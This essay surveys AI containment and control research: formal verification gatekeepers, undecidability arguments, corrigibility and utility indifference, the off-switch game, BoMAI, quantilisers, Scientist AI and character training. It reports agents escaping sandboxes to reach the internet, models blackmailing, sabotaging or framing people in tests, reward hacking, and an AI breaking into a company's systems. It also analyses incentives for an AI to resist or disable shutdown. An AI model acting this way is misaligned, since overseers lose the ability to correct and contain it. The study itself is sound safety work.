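ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which now has £59 million in funding, set out to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice. Its first plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed direction. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose, because it expected general models to learn many of the necessary skills anyway, and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and according to the new plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It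 is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that the agency dropped a planned round of funding for systems that combine software with physical equipment. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure, covering systems from Android phone code to the containment of AI agents. In a further call that is still open, ARIA says it is seeking components fit for real use, with proofs that rest on clearly stated assumptions about the attacker.

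ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But it does move the work to software, where proofs are most reliable because people can define what a program should do far more precisely than what should happen in a hospital or a power grid.

Proofs are also becoming much easier to produce. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. de Moura says this "was not expected to be possible yet". Trail of Bits mentions a genuine 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic. In September 2026, 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids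 flow, can break down, and Quanta Magazine reports that Lean has checked it.

The shortage of proofs that limited projects like seL4 may therefore be ending, which makes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal more practical than it was in 2023. Having more proofs does less to close the gap between the formal model and the real world. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. For example, proofs about compiled Lean programs depend on the runtime, the software those programs run on, and testers have already found a memory error in it.

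In 2026, OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet. A verified sandbox might have had fewer flaws for them to use. In Anthropic's exercises the same year, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. A proof that the sandbox software correctly enforced its settings would still have been valid, but Claude would have reached the internet anyway unless the specification had also covered the settings.

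## Does computability theory show that containment is impossible?

A gatekeeper can fail because its model of the world leaves something out. Some computer scientists raise a more basic objection, that even with a perfect model, no program could reliably tell harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues presented this as a theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). When a journal published the paper in 2021, many press reports treated it as proof that nobody could ever control a superintelligent machine. By then, the claim in the abstract had narrowed from "such containment" being impossible to only "total containment" being impossible.

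### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is false. Running the program could show that it stops, but could never show that it runs forever, because however long it has run, it might still stop later.

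The halting problem is to find a single test that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will finish on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the test to find out whether that program would finish if it were given its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, the test must be wrong, because Contrary runs forever if the answer is that it will finish and finishes if the answer is that it will run forever.

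### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues grant what most people would consider the hard part, a precise definition of harm. They then show that a perfect harm test would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then, if T finishes, does something that certainly harms people.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
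4. Give the new program to the harm test. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The harm test would therefore settle whether any program finishes. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm test.

To apply this to a superintelligent machine, they assume that it can run any program and that it can harm people.

The proof is correct, but it uses an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A sealed computer blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones, so it fails this definition even if nothing gets out. The second step of the proof relies on a perfect seal, since T must be unable to hurt anyone while it runs. The theorem is about recognising harm, which is a different problem from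 keeping a system in.

The theorem also has no bearing on whether a system would try to escape. The program in the proof has no goal and does not search for gaps, and it would be just as hard to classify if its programmer had good intentions. The argument that capable systems will escape has four premises. The theorem concerns only the last, that a gap exists, and only for a barrier that must classify every possible program correctly.

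### Rice's theorem

The same argument works for much more than harm, because the program could do anything after T finishes. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no test can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even be able to tell when a machine has become superintelligent.

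But they state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered every property of a program. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on its text, not on what it computes. Fox (2024) builds on this distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A machine might write a secret into its memory, where someone could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Two machines that always give the same answers could therefore differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

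Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this does little to show that a harm test is possible, because the five-step proof doesn't use the theorem. Fox also suspects that containment is still undecidable. Fox's point is more useful to designers, since Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a test that checks how a program is written and rejects any program in the wrong style.

Fox also argues that intelligence can't overcome these limits. An intelligent machine is a physical device, and as far as anyone knows, no physical device can compute what a Turing machine can't. A contained superintelligence couldn't predict every program either, including the ones its guards run.

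### One program or every program

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within weeks of the journal article. The reply points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) also calls it a misreading to think that undecidability rules out a safety proof for a given program. The search for a proof may fail, and there is no rule for when to give up.

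An example from the original paper illustrates this. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether the leading candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 other programs. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that it was, though the general problem remains undecidable.

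Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They accept that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works in every case, and that in practice people could tolerate a small error rate. But they think a superintelligent machine would be able to run any program, so proving it safe would mean proving all programs safe. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That answer is weaker now, because today's agents routinely write and run new programs. Still, people can put time limits on those programs, which guarantees that they finish. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building such a limit into the AI itself and assembling the AI from operations already proved safe, instead of testing an arbitrary model afterwards.

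Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest recent claim of impossibility in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can, in principle, decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, or predict for every self-modifying system whether it will remain safe after its next change. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

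This conclusion goes too far. The theorem covers systems that are allowed to rewrite themselves in any way. A system that could install a new version only after a checker proved it safe might keep changing indefinitely, but it would have to forgo improvements that the checker couldn't verify. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply if the permitted changes are restricted, though this limits self-improvement somewhat.

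For real neural networks, the amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A program can always decide whether two such networks behave identically, but in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with their size. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites this and similar results as limits on any general way to certify alignment, but grants that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. A gatekeeper doesn't have to do these demanding computations.

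### A checker that refuses what it cannot prove

The theorem rules out a test that always answers and is always right. A checker is still possible if it approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others.

Suppose an AI system writes short programs to run the factory's pump, and no program may release more than five units. A checker could read each program without running it and calculate an upper limit on what it releases. For consecutive instructions, the checker adds the amounts. Where the program branches, the checker counts the larger amount. For a loop, it multiplies the amount released in one pass by the stated maximum number of repeats, and it rejects any loop that doesn't state one. It approves the program if the total is at most five.

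| Program | Most it can really release | Checker's limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2, then release 3 | 5 | 5 | Approved |
| If the tank is low, release 4, otherwise release 1 | 4 | 4 | Approved |
| If the temperature reading is above 20, release 4. Then, if the same reading is below 10, release 3 | 4 | 7 | Refused |
| Release 1 at a time until a sealed 4-unit tank is full | 4 | None | Refused |
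| Run some calculation, then release 6 | 6 if the calculation ends, otherwise 0 | 6 | Refused |

The checker's limit is never lower than the true maximum, so every program it approves is safe, and it can err only by rejecting safe programs. It always finishes because it reads each instruction once.

The program that releases 6 after a calculation has the same form as the one in the impossibility proof. It is safe only if the calculation never ends, which may be impossible to determine, but the checker refuses it either way. If the calculation never ends, the refusal is a mistake, but nothing is lost because the program would never have released any water.

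The checker's rejections matter for the temperature program and the tank program, because both are safe and useful. The AI system could get the tank program approved by adding "at most five times" to its loop. Designers could get the temperature program approved by giving the checker a rule for spotting conditions that can't both hold.

Better rules can approve more of the safe programs, but for programs in general, no set of rules can approve them all without also approving some harmful ones. If one could, people could apply the rules while running the program in a simulation and waiting for it to do harm. One of the two would always produce an answer, so together they would be a perfect harm test, which can't exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this kind of limit for gatekeepers of AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*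 (2026) proves a similar result, that beyond some threshold of complexity no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy.

None of these results establishes how many useful programs a good checker would refuse. It might be one in a million or nearly all of them, depending on the task and on how willing programmers are to write in a style the checker can analyze. The number matters for safety as well as convenience, because each time the checker refuses a useful plan, a system pursuing that result has more reason to get around the constraint.

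### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar argument to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They define a system as *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and as *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI*, an artificial general intelligence, if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

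The simplest case is a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will always finish. If the AI answers yes, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can therefore prove that the program finishes, but the AI can never say so.

Real computers are finite, and their answers are often only probable. Panigrahy and Sharan prove versions of their result for both cases. For any size $T$, there is a finite search problem that a safe, trusted system can't answer in much less than $T$ steps, although a person can prove the answer in a few lines. The conflict also remains if the system gives probabilities that only have to be accurate to within 25 percentage points.

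The result depends heavily on the definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that answered "don't know" to everything would count as safe. The definition of AGI is very demanding, because a system that fails a single contrived problem doesn't qualify. A mathematician who never made mistakes, and whose colleagues all accepted this, would also fail on a program that consulted that mathematician. The colleagues could see that the program stops, but the mathematician couldn't say so without making it false. Hardly anyone would conclude that the mathematician lacked general intelligence.

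Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be compatible with one another, and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do things that no machine can. For containment, the result adds little to the point already made with the cautious checker, that a program must sometimes decline to answer if it is never wrong.

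### Arguments from Gödel

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider compares such statements to the command "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey, and infers that control by explicit commands is flawed. But the paradox doesn't make an ordinary command, such as "Never release more than five units", any harder to enforce. A soldier couldn't carry out "Disobey this order" either, and armies still control soldiers with other orders.

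*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, concludes that nobody can ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, and gives two reasons. The first is the limits of deductive systems. These limits don't support the conclusion, because the existence of some unprovable statements doesn't mean that a given safety claim is unprovable, and the claim about the pump took one line to prove. The second is that AI systems are part of a physical world whose axioms we don't know. This is a good reason, but it is the familiar problem that a model may not match the world, which would remain even if Gödel's theorem were false.

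Haider has a better argument, based on Löb's theorem. The theorem, which is related to Gödel's, implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. Suppose an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good is designing a more powerful successor. It can't prove that everything the successor proves will be true. Any system that has to guarantee its successor's judgement faces this difficulty. A gatekeeper that stays in place can avoid it by requiring a proof for each plan the successor proposes, so that it doesn't have to trust the successor.

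People still have to trust the gatekeeper's foundations. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* lists four conditions under which a safety proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe, including that the proof checker works correctly and that its axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so people have to accept it on other grounds, as mathematicians have done for most of a century. In practice, the checker's code is the weaker point. The faults found in Lean's kernel in 2026 were programming mistakes, which the developers could repair without changing the axioms.

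## Can a system be built that has no reason to leave?

Designers could try to build a system that gains nothing by leaving, instead of relying on a checker to stop it. Yudkowsky calls this the non-adversarial principle, the design rule that "the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict" (Arbital, *Non-adversarial principle*).

Everything a program does follows from how people built it, so if a program is searching for ways to outwit its makers, the design has failed, even if the search finds nothing. The makers should fix the design rather than add a part to counteract it. Yudkowsky still wants barriers, but only as a fallback, like the concrete shell that engineers build around a nuclear reactor in case of a meltdown they don't expect. Developers should keep a new system off the internet, and if it ever tries to get there, they should be astonished and look for the assumption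 that failed. By this standard, OpenAI responded badly in early July 2026, when it closed one way out of the sandboxes and then restarted the tests that had led its agents to look for one.

Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* concludes that for every safety measure, designers should immediately ask how to keep it from setting the system against them. Before enclosing a computer in fifteen metres of concrete, for example, they should ask how to build an agent that cares only about what happens inside the enclosure.

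A proposal meets this standard if the constraint isn't binding, meaning that the agent would behave the same way without it. A penalty for deception wouldn't meet it, because an agent that gains from its designers' false beliefs would still have a reason to look for an unpenalised way to mislead them.

### An off switch the system doesn't mind

An off switch shows how hard it is to remove a motive one piece at a time. If designers give a system the extra goal of having an off switch, it will keep the switch but prefer that nobody uses it. If they add that the switch should work whenever people want to use it, the system will prefer that people not want to. If they add that the system itself must shut down when told, it may build a second program to finish its task.

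In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the name *corrigible* to the kind of system designers want, one that at least tolerates attempts to correct it or turn it off, and preferably helps. A corrigible system doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and it makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

They then tried to write a score that would make a system behave this way towards a stop button. Suppose the factory program's expected score on a normal day is 84 points, and there is a one in four chance that staff will press the button. If a shutdown is worth 0, the program's expected score falls to 63. Blocking the button would raise it back to 84, so the program would give up as many as 21 points to block it. If a shutdown is worth 100, the program gains by getting staff to press the button, perhaps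 by doing something alarming. If a shutdown is worth exactly 84, it has no reason to do either. But a fixed figure stops working when circumstances change. If a drought cut the normal score to zero, a shutdown would still be worth 84, and the program would have a strong reason to get staff to press the button.

The solution they examined, *utility indifference*, adjusts the figure automatically. It goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. For a superintelligent AI, getting control of the detonator would be only a slight extra difficulty, so Armstrong considered an AI that was indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, $U_N$ is the score for normal work and $U_S$ is the score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button,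 the system receives

$$U_S + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}],$$

where both averages depend on what the system did before anyone could press the button. The middle term pays the system what it would have expected from carrying on, and the last term takes away what it expects to score for shutting down. On average, the total is the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the system won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed it, only $U_S$ can still vary, so the system does best by shutting down properly.

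This removes the motive to resist the button, but it also removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose the program is writing software for a second pump, and making that pump obey the stop button would lower the program's score in normal work by a hundredth of a point. The program won't do it, because the compensation would make up the loss if the second pump kept running after a press and spoiled the shutdown. Q-learning, which ignores overrides during training, has a similar drawback. Indifference may be worse than it sounds for a system that rewrites its own code, because the system could leave the shutdown code out of its next version.

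Soares and colleagues also found that this compensation can give a system a reason to press its own stop button. Suppose a system will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The compensation after a press matches that score, so the system expects 10 either way and builds the arm. In effect, it acts as if bad news won't count if it triggers a shutdown. A system that couldn't reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

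They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the second pump seemed harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They concluded that even this small part of corrigibility was "wide-open".

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite approach of making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, and the shutdown would alert people to what it could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that a system of this kind would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious. A system with access to its own shutdown button would also press it before doing any useful work, so people would have to keep the button out of reach until the system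 finished its task. They would then be deliberately building a barrier to stop the system from doing what it wants. This may still be a good trade, since reaching the button would make the system harmless, but it doesn't satisfy the non-adversarial principle.

### The off-switch game

The compensation in utility indifference has to be exactly right because the system treats a button press like any other event. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a reason why a robot might prefer to let a human control its off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait while they decide whether to switch it off.

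Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good and chooses rationally, the plan goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot keeps the switch working because the person would use it only if the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

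The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. The table also includes a case where the person makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
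| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better to bypass the fallible judge. In this example, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing a person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the interaction differently but starts from the same finding, that a robot defers less when it is certain of what a person wants and knows the person is irrational.

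Critics of constraints could fairly use this result. A more capable system will usually have better grounds for confidence, while its human supervisors will keep making mistakes at about the same rate. If the system pursues what is good for people and its confidence is justified, they lose little when it stops deferring. The danger is that the system will be confident but wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

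Uncertainty doesn't help if the designers have misdescribed what the system should be uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and want to find out. But it would resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging everyone, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Uncertainty also helps only if the robot regards the person's choice as informative. In the original example, if the robot thought that people used the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would do better to disable the switch and get 2.

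The off-switch game therefore removes the motive only for a robot that already has the right goal, is uncertain about it in the right way, and trusts the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the goal in their model and don't explain how to give it to a neural network.

### A room that makes the outside useless

A designer who can't give a system the right goal might still arrange its situation so that nothing outside can help it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards points. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero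 points.

BoMAI is *myopic*, meaning it chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. While the door is shut, nothing it does can affect the outside world. By the time the operator leaves and acts on its advice, the episode's rewards are already fixed. BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to give it a fortune, but the money would arrive too late to increase its reward. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, no path leads from its actions through the outside world to the rewards it is trying to maximise.

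OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also had a short-term aim, to pass a test, but in their case outside help did appear to be available in time. Myopia removes the motive to leave only if outside help can't arrive before the task ends. BoMAI's lack of ambition therefore depends on its room being properly sealed. If someone left a network cable connected, BoMAI could gain by using it to interfere with its own reward before the episode ended.

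Whether a system has a reason to leave also depends on what it believes about the barrier. Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI has to learn how its world works and might learn something subtly wrong. It could come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. It might then trick the operator into starting a process outside the barrier that would later alter the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit its experience equally well.

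The design deals with this by giving a lower initial probability to models of the world that need more memory to make predictions during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode. A model without that link doesn't have to simulate it until the door opens, so it should need less memory.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models, and keeps to them, approaches 1. A model counts as harmless if its rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused in the same episode. The theorem needs these assumptions:

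- BoMAI's initial set of possible models includes a true description of the world, with a probability above zero.
- Every harmful model that predicts almost perfectly needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. To support it, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those built for larger environments used more memory. This shows that the assumption can be tested, but it is weak evidence that the assumption holds for a system that models the whole world.

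The theorem also sets no limit on how long BoMAI takes to become harmless, so BoMAI might be ambitious for any finite number of episodes first. Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a pattern for practical systems to copy. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

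Even a working BoMAI could cause unintended harm, because it is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, and these may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as a dangerous failure, because people can find the mistake and try again. That is reasonable for a mathematical argument but less so for a drug design, where the operator may find the mistake only after patients have taken the drug. BoMAI's design also excludes most of what companies now want from agents, which is to act in the outside world during a task.

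### Settling for a good plan

Agents that have to act outside a box could instead search less hard for the best action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such agent, the *quantiliser*, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Its designers start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. The quantiliser ranks these by how well they should achieve its goal and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q$ at 1, it imitates the person. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among things the person might conceivably do.

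The safety guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. When the quantiliser confines itself to the best hundredth of ordinary actions, each action in that hundredth becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely, so

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{\text{ordinary expected harm}}{q}.$$

If a person would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with $q$ at 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous, and even if the ranking puts them all at the top. A maximiser has no such bound, because it might choose a disastrous action every time.

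The bound covers a single choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, the person's chance of causing a disaster is about 1%, but the quantiliser's could be as high as 63%. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent that issues thousands of commands has much the same problem, unless it chooses once among whole plans.

The bound also protects only against actions that are rare in the ordinary distribution. Suppose that distribution comes from a language model, and 1% of its plans use a loophole and score higher than all the others. A quantiliser with $q$ at 0.01 will then use the loophole every time, just as a maximiser would. Liu and colleagues' language models produced many such plans without any extra training, so these plans may not be rare enough in a distribution learned from human text for the bound to help. Designers could raise $q$, but then the quantiliser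 would do little better than the model it started from.

A quantiliser still ranks plans by how well they serve its goal, so if escaping would help, escape plans still come near the top. Quantilising limits how much weight that ranking gets and confines the search to things people do, which makes an escape less likely but doesn't remove the reason for one. A common worry is that agents that settle for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the work for them. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would avoid this if such a step were very unlikely under its distribution of ordinary actions. That assumption seems less safe now that people routinely hand tasks to AI agents.

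### Prediction without a purpose

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" whose main parts are a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities and take no actions. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio pursues the idea, says that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

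Ordinary language models may pick up human drives from the text they imitate, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain the text. If the training data included the sentence "I must not be switched off", an ordinary model would learn when to write such a sentence, while Scientist AI would learn that someone wrote it and look for the most likely reason. To make this possible, the designers label the data to distinguish statements of fact from reports that someone asserted them.

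A predictor could still acquire a purpose through its training. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If training rewarded such successes, the predictor could score higher by making forecasts that cause their own outcomes. LawZero's design therefore never adjusts the system based on what happens after people read its answers. This prevents the answers from affecting the predictor's score by changing the world, as the sealed room does for BoMAI, but without a room.

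In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical safety case for this predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a framework for AI that makes honest predictions "without pursuing goals of its own". The argument concerns a system trained to approximate ideal probabilities given its data. A real network will match those probabilities only roughly, and its errors could in principle follow a pattern that serves some goal. Experiments with capable networks would have to show whether the errors do.

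Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each of a thousand actions is to make money, carry out the best one, and repeat. The loop as a whole would be an optimiser, and its objective could give it reasons to evade constraints even if the predictor had no goals. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that companies see agents as the place "where they can make the fast buck", and that a safe method could still be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero has set up a board to help it with decisions about such risks.

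Bengio's more immediate plan is to use the predictor as a gatekeeper for agents. The predictor would have no motive to collude with an agent or let it out, which is an advantage over using one agent to guard another. But the gatekeeper leaves the agent's motives unchanged and only adds another barrier to its escape.

### Teaching a system to care

Hinton would keep the agent and change what it cares about. At the Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he argued that the only good example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. Evolution gave mothers instincts that make them respond to a baby's cries, and Hinton wants developers to build something similar into AI. He expects that a system with such an instinct wouldn't want to lose it, because it wouldn't want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how, technically, to build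 such a system.

The comparison is better than the tiger cub in one respect, because it concerns what the system wants rather than how strong the cage is. But Hinton's proposal provides only care, not corrigibility. A good mother often overrules her child. She won't let a toddler play with the stove, and she wouldn't let the toddler decide whether she lives. Without wishing to harm anyone, a maternal AI might still evade a constraint that it thought was bad for us, like the car that gives its passenger no off switch. If its idea of our welfare were slightly wrong, its reluctance to lose the maternal instinct would also make the mistake hard to correct.

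The closest thing in current practice is *character training*, in which developers try to teach a model values that it will apply in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways to do this at Anthropic. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

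Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much data of a different kind. In these conversations, a person faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%,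 although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that training can change more than the behaviour it targets. But the same research shows how easily good test results could mislead developers. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently learned something closer to a rule for one type of dilemma than a general reason to behave well.

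Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs. If so, its values are partly tied to the role of Claude, and it can drop that role without deciding to act against those values.

Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still broke into a real company's systems during a hacking exercise, so whatever the training taught it about blackmail didn't reliably carry over. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. Newer Claude models have tried to leave simulated sandboxes less often, though character training may not be the reason. In *Interpretability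 team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models, and that research is becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning.

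These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training transfers to some distant situations, and Lindsey's remark is about how often that happens in practice. The situations that matter most are the hardest to train for. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates control over an AI's motivations from control over its options, and wants motivations that hold up even where going rogue would succeed. Developers can't safely train on such cases, so they have to train the system where escape would fail or is only simulated, and rely on what it learned to carry over.

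If character training works, it removes the motive. A model that cares about not harming strangers gains nothing it values from breaking into a stranger's computer, just as the businessman who is glad to pay tax gains nothing from a shelter. If the training works only in familiar settings, the model has learned one more rule, and a model can disregard a rule by deciding that it doesn't apply, as Mythos 5 did.

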